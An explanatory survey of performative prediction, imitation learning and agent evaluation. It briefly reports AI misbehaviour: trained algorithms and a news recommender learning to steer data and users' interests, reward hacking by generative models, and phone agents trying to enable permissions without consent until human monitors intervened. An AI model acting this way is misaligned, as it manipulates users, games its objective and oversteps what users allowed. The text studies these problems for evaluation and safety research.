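Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether algorithms learn to steer without being told to. Auto-induced distributional shift is their term for a change in the data caused by the algorithm's own behaviour. They built small simulated tasks in which steering improves the score, but the designer wants the algorithm to improve it only by predicting well.

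In one task, the algorithm predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best honest prediction is zero for each. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will have no variance in the next round. If both numbers normally have a variance of 1, honest predictions have an expected total squared error of 2 per round. Always predicting slightly more than 0.5 for the second number lowers the expected error to about 1.25 (own calculation). As with the optimal model in the coin example, the error added by predicting away from the average is smaller than the reduction in variance.

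Ordinary gradient descent passed this test because its steps depend only on the current error, not on how they affect the next round. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many learners side by side. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst fifth of the learners with copies of the best fifth and slightly varies settings such as the learning rate. A learner that has already removed the variance has a lower error when the method compares scores, so the method copies it. With large groups of learners, training often led to steering, even though the loss function had not changed.

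The other task is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move. Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round but lowers the next round's reward by a full point. Krueger and colleagues set the agent to maximize only the current reward, so it should always defect. Cooperation is a sign that it is accounting for its influence on the future. Again, ordinary training almost never led to cooperation, but adding population-based training often did, especially with large groups and short intervals.

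To find the cause, they replaced population-based training with an outer procedure that maximised the total reward over each interval. Agents then cooperated only if the interval was longer than one round, so optimising over a longer period is enough to produce cooperation. But population-based training led to cooperation even with intervals of one round, so there had to be another cause as well.

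In an experiment with Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from past rewards, the agent kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time in three of five runs, even without any outer procedure. Correlation between its successive actions seems to explain this. The agent usually repeated its previous action, so it mostly cooperated after already cooperating, when rewards are higher. This made cooperating look about as good as defecting.

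Krueger and colleagues used context swapping, which rotates the learners through separate copies of the task so that one learner's investment benefits the next learner to arrive. This reduced steering in both tasks to nearly the level seen with ordinary training. The main exception was the prisoner's dilemma with ten learners and intervals of one round, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

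Context swapping did not work well in a more realistic simulation of a news recommender, where users become more interested in the topics they see and use the service more when they like its top article. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests and the mix of users faster. After a few hundred steps, typically only one type of user remained. Once accuracy exceeded 60%, recommenders trained this way caused larger shifts than equally accurate ordinary ones.

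Krueger and colleagues built the shifts into their simulation, so it provides no evidence about how strongly real news feeds change their readers. It does show that the training method can affect how much a recommender steers, even when the performance measure stays the same. A company that runs many versions of a recommender and keeps copying the most successful ones does something similar to population-based training, and may reward steering without meaning to.

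Later work extended the concern to generative models. According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, Pan and colleagues showed in 2024 how a model's influence on its surroundings can encourage reward hacking, or scoring well on an objective in a way its designers did not intend. Accuracy tests did not detect the resulting harm to others.

### When steering is the purpose

Many predictions are meant to change the outcome they predict. Krueger and colleagues give the example of a system that warns drivers of an imminent collision. If it works, drivers brake and most of its predictions turn out false. A school that forecasts which pupils will drop out also hopes its forecasts will turn out false. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that the school intends this effect, even though it makes the model hard to train and evaluate.

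For such a school, performative risk can be the wrong thing to minimise. Suppose that, of 100 pupils with poor grades, 60 would drop out without tutoring and 30 would drop out with it, and that the school tutors every pupil its model flags. Flagging all 100 produces 70 errors, one for each pupil who graduates, while flagging none produces 60, one for each pupil who drops out. Flagging none therefore has the lower performative risk, but twice as many pupils drop out. Flagging all of them would have the lower risk only if tutoring prevented fewer than 20 of the 60 dropouts (own calculations).

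The school could instead use a loss that counts dropouts and the cost of tutoring. Hardt and colleagues note that learning and steering remain distinct under any objective, but with this loss the school would be asking for a model that steers pupils towards graduation. A randomised trial can support this choice too. Kim and Perdomo's method for outcome performativity learns one model of the outcomes that works for a whole class of loss functions, so the school could use the same data to compare rules by accuracy and by dropouts.

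It is harder to write down a loss that includes everything people care about. A default costs the lender money, but it also impoverishes the borrower, and Hardt and Mendler-Dünner observe that supervised learning typically leaves out the harm to the borrower. They cite work by Liu and colleagues in which common fairness rules, imposed on a lender's model, did not necessarily help a disadvantaged group in the long run. They also discuss social burden, which is roughly the effort that qualified applicants must make to get accepted. They report that when applicants follow the standard best-response rule, the performatively optimal model imposes at least as much social burden as any model that would be optimal under a broad class of other behavioural assumptions.

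A model with low average loss can also be much less accurate for a minority group. Peet-Pare, Hegde and Fyshe (2022), in *Long Term Fairness for Minority Groups via Performative Distributionally Robust Optimization*, generated artificial data in which 80% of people belonged to one group and 20% to another, and no linear model could fit both well. Ordinary retraining converged to a model that was correct for 89% of the majority but only 54% of the minority. When they gave more weight to cases with high losses, accuracy was 69% for the majority and 67% for the minority under the weakest population response they tested, but overall accuracy fell from 83% to 68%. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much one values equal treatment, which can't be determined from the average loss.

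Krueger and colleagues doubt that designers can list every acceptable and unacceptable way to improve a score, so they try to control which incentives an algorithm responds to. Hiding the effects of a recommender's predictions from it could keep it from manipulating readers, but the same approach would be a drawback in a collision warning system, because it would hide the effect the system is meant to produce.

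### How this differs from Goodhart's law

Much of this is Goodhart's law, which Kehrenberg and colleagues quote as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The law applies to applicants who close credit lines only to improve their score. It also applies to the school in the example above, if the school treats low performative risk as a sign of a useful model and then selects models for low risk. The risk figure is still correct in that case, but a low figure is no longer a reliable sign that the model helps keep pupils in school.

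However, performative prediction can occur without anyone pursuing a measure. In an example from Kehrenberg and colleagues, drivers follow a navigation service onto the fastest route and congest it. The drivers only want to get home and aren't trying to influence the forecast. A single forecast can have this effect even if nobody selected it for its accuracy.

A population's response can also make a measure better. For example, the lender's higher interest rate for flagged applicants made its flag a more reliable sign of default.

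Goodhart's law can also apply without any performative effect. When the lender picked the best of 1,000 random guessers, it made the holdout score a target, and the winning score no longer measured accuracy well, even though the borrowers had not changed.

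## Policies whose actions decide which situations they face

The models discussed so far make one prediction about each person. A program that drives a car or operates a phone follows a policy, a rule that turns observations into actions. It makes many decisions in a row, and each one affects which situations it faces next. If a driving policy drifts to the right, its car ends up near the edge of the road more often than a good driver's car does on the same road. The population of situations a policy faces therefore depends on the policy, even if nobody reacts to its deployment.

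### The distribution of visited states

The standard description of such problems is the Markov decision process. At each step, the environment is in some state and the policy chooses an action. The dynamics are the probabilities of each possible next state, which depend only on the current state and the action. Each step also brings a reward or a penalty.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) defines the distribution of states that a policy θ visits, written D(θ) here. If the policy runs for H steps, D(θ) is the average of the state distributions at those steps. To draw a case from D(θ), one runs the policy and takes the state at one of the H steps, picked at random.

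Perdomo and colleagues describe reinforcement learning, in which a program learns a policy from rewards, as a case of performative prediction. The policy is the model, and the population is the states the policy visits and the actions it takes there.

Kehrenberg and colleagues describe performative prediction as a simple Markov decision process in which every action is the deployment of a model. This is compatible with describing reinforcement learning as performative prediction, because the two descriptions count steps differently. Kehrenberg and colleagues count an entire deployment as one step, while the other description counts each action within a task. Perdomo and colleagues prefer not to treat every problem as reinforcement learning, since the general framework loses the structure that makes performative prediction tractable.

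### An error rate of 1% over 100 steps

In imitation learning, a policy learns to copy an expert, such as a human driver. Suppose developers record the expert φ, train a policy θ on some of the recordings and hold out the rest. At each held-out step, they check whether θ would have chosen the expert's action. The share of wrong choices estimates Risk(θ, D(φ)), the policy's error rate in the situations the expert faces.

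Suppose this error rate is 1%, a task has 100 steps, errors at different steps are independent, and a single error leaves the policy off course for the rest of the task. The policy is still on course after t steps with probability 0.99^t, so the expected number of off-course steps is the sum of 1 − 0.99^t from t = 1 to 100, which is about 37. If every off-course step counts as an error, the holdout error is 1% but the performative risk is about 37%. The table gives the expected number of off-course steps for tasks of different lengths (own calculations).

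| Error rate in the expert's states | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.05 | 4.9 | 368 |
| 1% | 0.5 | 37 | 901 |

As long as errors are rare, a task ten times as long has nearly a hundred times as many off-course steps. Ross and Bagnell (2010) proved a general bound of this kind in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*. If a policy errs with probability p in the expert's states and each step costs between 0 and 1, its total cost over H steps exceeds the expert's by at most H²p. The bound holds because the policy visits the same states as the expert until its first error. The probability that it ever errs is therefore at most Hp, and the first error can raise the cost of at most H steps.

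With p = 1% and H = 100, the bound is 100 steps, which is the entire task. A policy can do this badly. If it gets the first step of every task wrong but would get all the other steps right in the expert's states, its holdout error is 1% and it is off course for all 100 steps. A policy that gets every step wrong in one task out of 100 and none wrong in the others has the same holdout error, but it is off course for only one step per task on average (own calculations).

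Ross and colleagues cite a similar result by Kääriäinen about predicting a sequence one element at a time. In training, the model receives the correct previous element, but in use it receives its own last prediction. For an error rate of 1% and a sequence of 100 elements, Kääriäinen's formula gives about 29 mistakes (own calculation).

Thresholdout could prevent overfitting to the recordings, but each complete recording would have to count as one case because the steps within it are not independent. It would still return about 1%, which is correct for the expert's states.

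### Collecting data under the learner's own policy

The expert's recordings contain few examples of how to get back on course, since the expert rarely leaves it. Ross and colleagues' remedy, an algorithm called DAgger, collects such examples by running the learner's own policy:

1. It records the expert and trains a first policy on these recordings.
2. It runs the current policy and asks the expert which action would have been right in each state the policy visited.
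3. It adds these answers to all the earlier data and trains the next policy on the whole collection.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3, then picks the policy that does best in validation.

After enough rounds, at least one of the policies has a low error rate in the states it visits itself. Its error rate depends on how well the best single policy could have copied the expert in all the collected states.

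How much the remaining errors add to the total cost depends on whether the expert could recover from them. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add if the expert takes over immediately. Over H steps, a policy that errs with probability p in its own states then has a total cost at most uHp higher than the expert's. If the expert needs five steps to get back on course, u is 5, so an error rate of 1% adds at most 5 to the total cost of a 100-step task (own calculation). If even the expert can't recover, u can be as large as H, and the bound is again quadratic in H.

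DAgger's guarantee, like the later theorem of Farina and Perdomo, comes from the theory of no-regret algorithms. In the earlier threshold example, retraining on all past data led to predictions no better than a coin toss, because the outcomes depended on the model. In imitation learning, however, the right action in a given state is the same whichever policy is running, so a policy that copies the expert in every state does well in every round.

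The method can take a lot of expert time, since an expert has to judge many states that only a flawed policy would reach, and it requires running that policy. Ross and colleagues let the expert control some steps in early rounds, but they report that handing control to the learner after the first round often works best.

### When longer tasks need no more recordings

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that simply copying recordings can do much better than the quadratic bound suggests. The paper uses the logarithmic loss, which is −ln of the probability the policy gave to the expert's action. The sum of these losses over a recording is −ln of the probability of the whole sequence of actions, so the loss measures how well the policy reproduces entire recordings.

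In a simplified case, the expert always takes the same action in the same state, and the developers have K candidate policies, including the expert's own. They pick any candidate that agrees with the expert at every step of n recordings. A candidate that departs from the expert in a share q of all tasks agrees with all n recordings with probability (1 − q)^n. With probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen policy therefore departs from the expert in at most a share ln(K/δ)/n of tasks. For a million candidates, 1,000 recordings and 95% probability, this limit is 1.7% (own calculation).

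This result does not depend on the number of steps, H. If only task success counts, the policy's success rate is at most 1.7 percentage points below the expert's, however long the task. If every step counts, the expected loss is at most 1.7 steps out of 100 or 17 out of 1,000, so this limit grows in proportion to H instead of H².

Foster and colleagues prove that growth with H disappears under the following conditions:

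- The total reward for a task has a fixed range.
- The class of candidate policies contains the expert's policy.
- The class does not become much more complex as tasks get longer. This holds if one set of parameters governs all steps, but if every step needs its own separately learned rule, another factor of H returns.

When every step can earn a reward and the expert sometimes chooses at random, quadratic growth is unavoidable in general, though a condition similar to recoverability can remove it. They also prove that consulting the expert during training, as DAgger does, cannot reduce the required data without further assumptions about the class of policies. They accept that doing so often helps in practice, but think existing theoretical assumptions are too coarse to explain why.

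In experiments with a simulated walking robot and the Atari game Beam Rider, the learned policy's shortfall relative to the expert, adjusted for the range of rewards, did not grow with task length when the number of expert recordings was fixed. In Beam Rider, it shrank slightly as the task got longer. Results for text generation were similar but less clear.

The calculation that gave 37 off-course steps is consistent with this. It assumes the error rate stays at 1% per step as tasks get longer. In Foster and colleagues' setting, the number of recordings stays the same, but longer recordings contain more steps to learn from, so the error rate per step can fall.

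One test based on the simplified case is to measure the share of held-out recordings in which the policy departs from the expert at least once. The policy and the expert follow the same path until the first departure, so this share is also how often the policy departs from the expert in its own runs. In the 100-step example, the share is 63%, which is an upper limit on the performative risk, and the risk itself is 37% (own calculation). The limit can be calculated without knowing the sensitivity ε, but it can be far above the actual risk because it counts harmless departures as failures.

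### Environments with memory

Tasks in these examples start afresh each time. A population of borrowers does not, since each new model meets people whom earlier models have already affected. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, replace the distribution map with a transition map Tr. If the last population was D_(t−1) and the lender deploys θ_t, the next population is

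D_t = Tr(D_(t−1); θ_t).

In one of their examples, the new population is a mixture of the previous one and the one the current model would eventually produce. A test that ends too early can rank models wrongly, as with the borrowers who responded half to the previous model. If 75% of the mixture is last month's population, a lender in the coin example that switches from φ = 0 would see θ = 0.2 ahead for three months, and θ = 1/3, the better model, ahead only from the fourth (own calculation).

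If the next population depends strongly enough on the previous one, the population can swing between two states forever, even when the same model stays in use. Brown and colleagues rule this out by requiring that the next population move by at most ε per unit of change in the previous population, plus ε per unit of change in the model, with ε below 1. Each model then has one population that repeated deployment leads to. The model and that population form a stable pair if no other model does better on that population.

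Memory can prevent retraining from converging. Brown and colleagues consider an outcome that equals 1 + εy + εθ, where y is the previous outcome and θ is the current prediction. Retraining sets θ equal to y, so each change in the model is 2ε times the last. With ε = 0.6, the changes grow by 20% per round. At the same ε but without the εy term, retraining would converge to a prediction of 2.5 (own calculation).

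A lender could wait for the population to settle before each retraining. Brown and colleagues prove that this also leads to a stable pair, but their general bound on the number of deployments is larger than the one for immediate retraining. When the population consists of groups that learn about a new model at different speeds, the two approaches need about the same number of deployments, but waiting requires fewer retrainings.

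### When the environment reacts to the policy

The two problems occur together when a policy acts repeatedly in an environment whose dynamics depend on that policy. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022) gives the example of self-driving cars, which may change how pedestrians and other drivers behave. In its framework, the deployed policy determines both the rewards and the dynamics. The value of policy θ in the environment that deploying φ produces corresponds to the decoupled risk. Performative stability and optimality are defined as before, except that the goal is to maximize reward instead of minimizing risk.

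Their simplest example has a single state and two actions, a and b. If a policy plays a with probability θ, a earns 1/2 − εθ and b earns 1/2 + εθ. With ε = 0.2, always playing b earns 0.5 per step. This policy is stable because a would also earn 0.5 under the rewards it produces. Playing a a quarter of the time changes the rewards to 0.45 for a and 0.55 for b, which gives the highest possible average, 0.525. But retraining on those rewards would switch to always playing b, and both actions would then earn 0.5 (own calculations).

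Mandal and colleagues prove that retraining converges if the objective includes a large enough penalty on visiting some combinations of state and action much more often than others. The required penalty can be far larger than the total reward. One example is a task with ten states and four actions, rewards of at most 1, and sensitivities of 0.01 for both rewards and dynamics. If a reward k steps ahead is multiplied by 0.9^k, the total reward is at most 10, while the penalty would be at least 2.4 million (own calculation). In such a case, the theorem guarantees convergence to a policy that the rewards barely affect.

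A stable policy can be a poor one. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) simulates an environment with four actions, where the reward for an action is the probability that the deployed policy chooses it. Retraining started from a policy that chose all actions equally often, and never changed it. That policy earns 0.25 per step, whereas always choosing the same action would earn 1 (own calculation). The paper's algorithm, which aims for the optimal policy, did not get stuck there.

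Some environments change only gradually after a new deployment. *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (2024) proposes a retraining method for this setting that combines data from several deployments. When the environment depends strongly on its previous state, this method needs fewer samples per round than methods that use only the latest data.

### What a simulator can reproduce

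If the dynamics are fixed, developers can run any policy in a faithful simulator and measure how it performs in the states its own actions lead to, including those it reaches by mistake. This lets them estimate the performative risk without deploying the policy. Reweighting the expert's recordings can't replace the simulator, because the weights are undefined for actions that the expert never took.

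A simulator with fixed dynamics is not enough to evaluate a policy that changes those dynamics. Suppose that before self-driving cars arrive, pedestrians step in front of a human-driven car at 2% of crossings, and each stop takes ten seconds (invented figures). A simulator that reproduces this behaviour exactly predicts a delay of 20 seconds per 100 crossings for a cautious self-driving car. Once self-driving cars are common, pedestrians learn that the cars always stop, so they step out at 10% of crossings and the delay rises to 100 seconds.

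The distinction between the two cases depends partly on what counts as a state. A pedestrian who sees one car brake and then crosses is reacting within the existing dynamics, and a good simulator can include this. In principle, the simulator could also include what pedestrians believe about self-driving cars and how those beliefs change, but its developers would then need data on how people learn about a policy that nobody has deployed yet.

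### Agents on recorded and live tasks

Language-model agents that operate phones and computers provide a practical test of how much the visited states matter. In a recorded test, the agent sees a screenshot from a human's recording and proposes an action, such as tapping or typing text. The test compares the proposal with the human's action, then shows the next recorded screenshot whatever the agent proposed. In a live test, the agent controls a real or emulated device, and a person or program checks whether it completed the task.

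Qu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation*, name two assumptions behind recorded tests. The first is that the agent stays on the recorded path. The second concerns the history of earlier steps, which the agent uses to choose its next action. The recorded history comes from a human and may lack the agent's own reasoning. They therefore tested a compromise that keeps the recorded screenshots but adds the agent's reasoning to the history at each step where it chose the recorded action.

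Qu and colleagues compared six models' results with their live success on AndroidWorld, a set of phone tasks with automatic checking. Accuracy per step in the compromise test correlated more closely with live success than accuracy in the ordinary recorded test. They still do not regard the compromise test as a replacement for live testing, since the agent never sees the consequences of its own mistakes.

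Evidence on how well recorded tests predict live results is mixed. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *DigiData*, tested phone agents with both kinds of test and concluded that accuracy per step is not a reliable measure. *OpenCUA* (2025), however, found a clear positive correlation between recorded accuracy per step and live success on computer tasks, following a power law. Its recorded test accepts several actions as correct at each step, and its live test allowed only 15 steps, which left agents little room to recover from errors. Without recovery, one would also expect a power law, because if steps succeed independently with probability s, a task of H steps succeeds with probability s^H (own calculation).

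Recorded tests can also underestimate an agent. Many count a task as completed only if the agent matches every recorded step, even though there is often more than one way to complete it. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agents for Computer Use* (2025) therefore calls this score a lower bound on real success, and cites an agent whose success rate rose from 12% to 36% when its developers tested it live. *UItron* (2025) also reports that the same models scored higher in live tests than in recorded ones. The score is a lower bound only if the live app behaves as it did in the recording and the agent acts the same way when it is given its own history instead of the recorded one.

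Whether a score based on recorded steps overstates or understates live success depends on whether it counts single steps or whole tasks. An agent that matches 95% of recorded steps, with independent errors, matches every step in only about 60% of ten-step tasks (own calculation). Its live success rate could be lower than 95% because errors compound, but higher than 60% because the agent can find other routes or correct its mistakes.

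*Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026) calculates how much correction helps a robot. If each step succeeds 80% of the time, a five-step task succeeds 33% of the time without checking. The task's success rate rises to 91% if a second model, with a measured accuracy of 93%, checks from camera images whether each step worked and the robot may retry up to five times. Two systems with the same success rate per step can therefore perform very differently, and a test that always returns the system to the recorded path does not measure this difference.

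Developers still use recordings because live tests have practical drawbacks. *ElderBench* (2026), a test of phone agents for older adults, mentions changing content, account states and login restrictions, which make live results hard to reproduce. Its recorded part merges several people's paths through a task into a graph, and an agent succeeds if its actions lead to the final state by any route in the graph. Agents therefore get credit for alternative routes, but only those that someone took during recording.

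Live tests can also cause harm, so Sun and colleagues had people watch the agents and stop unsafe actions. These monitors stepped in during 0.5% of runs, mostly when an agent tried to enable permissions without the user's consent.

These comparisons involve few models, and the relationship they show may not hold for later ones. If developers train agents to match recorded actions more closely, accuracy per step could rise without the agents getting better at recovering from errors.

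A live test measures an agent in the states it reaches itself, but usually not in an environment changed by its earlier use. In Sun and colleagues' test, people prepare the app before each task, for instance by making sure that an item the agent should delete exists. An assistant in daily use would start with the app as its previous tasks had left it, including any contacts it had misfiled.

Testing one agent also doesn't show what happens when many people use it. Suppose an agent that buys a concert ticket as soon as sales open succeeds in every live test. If 10,000 people then use it to compete for 500 tickets, at most 5% of them can succeed (own calculation).
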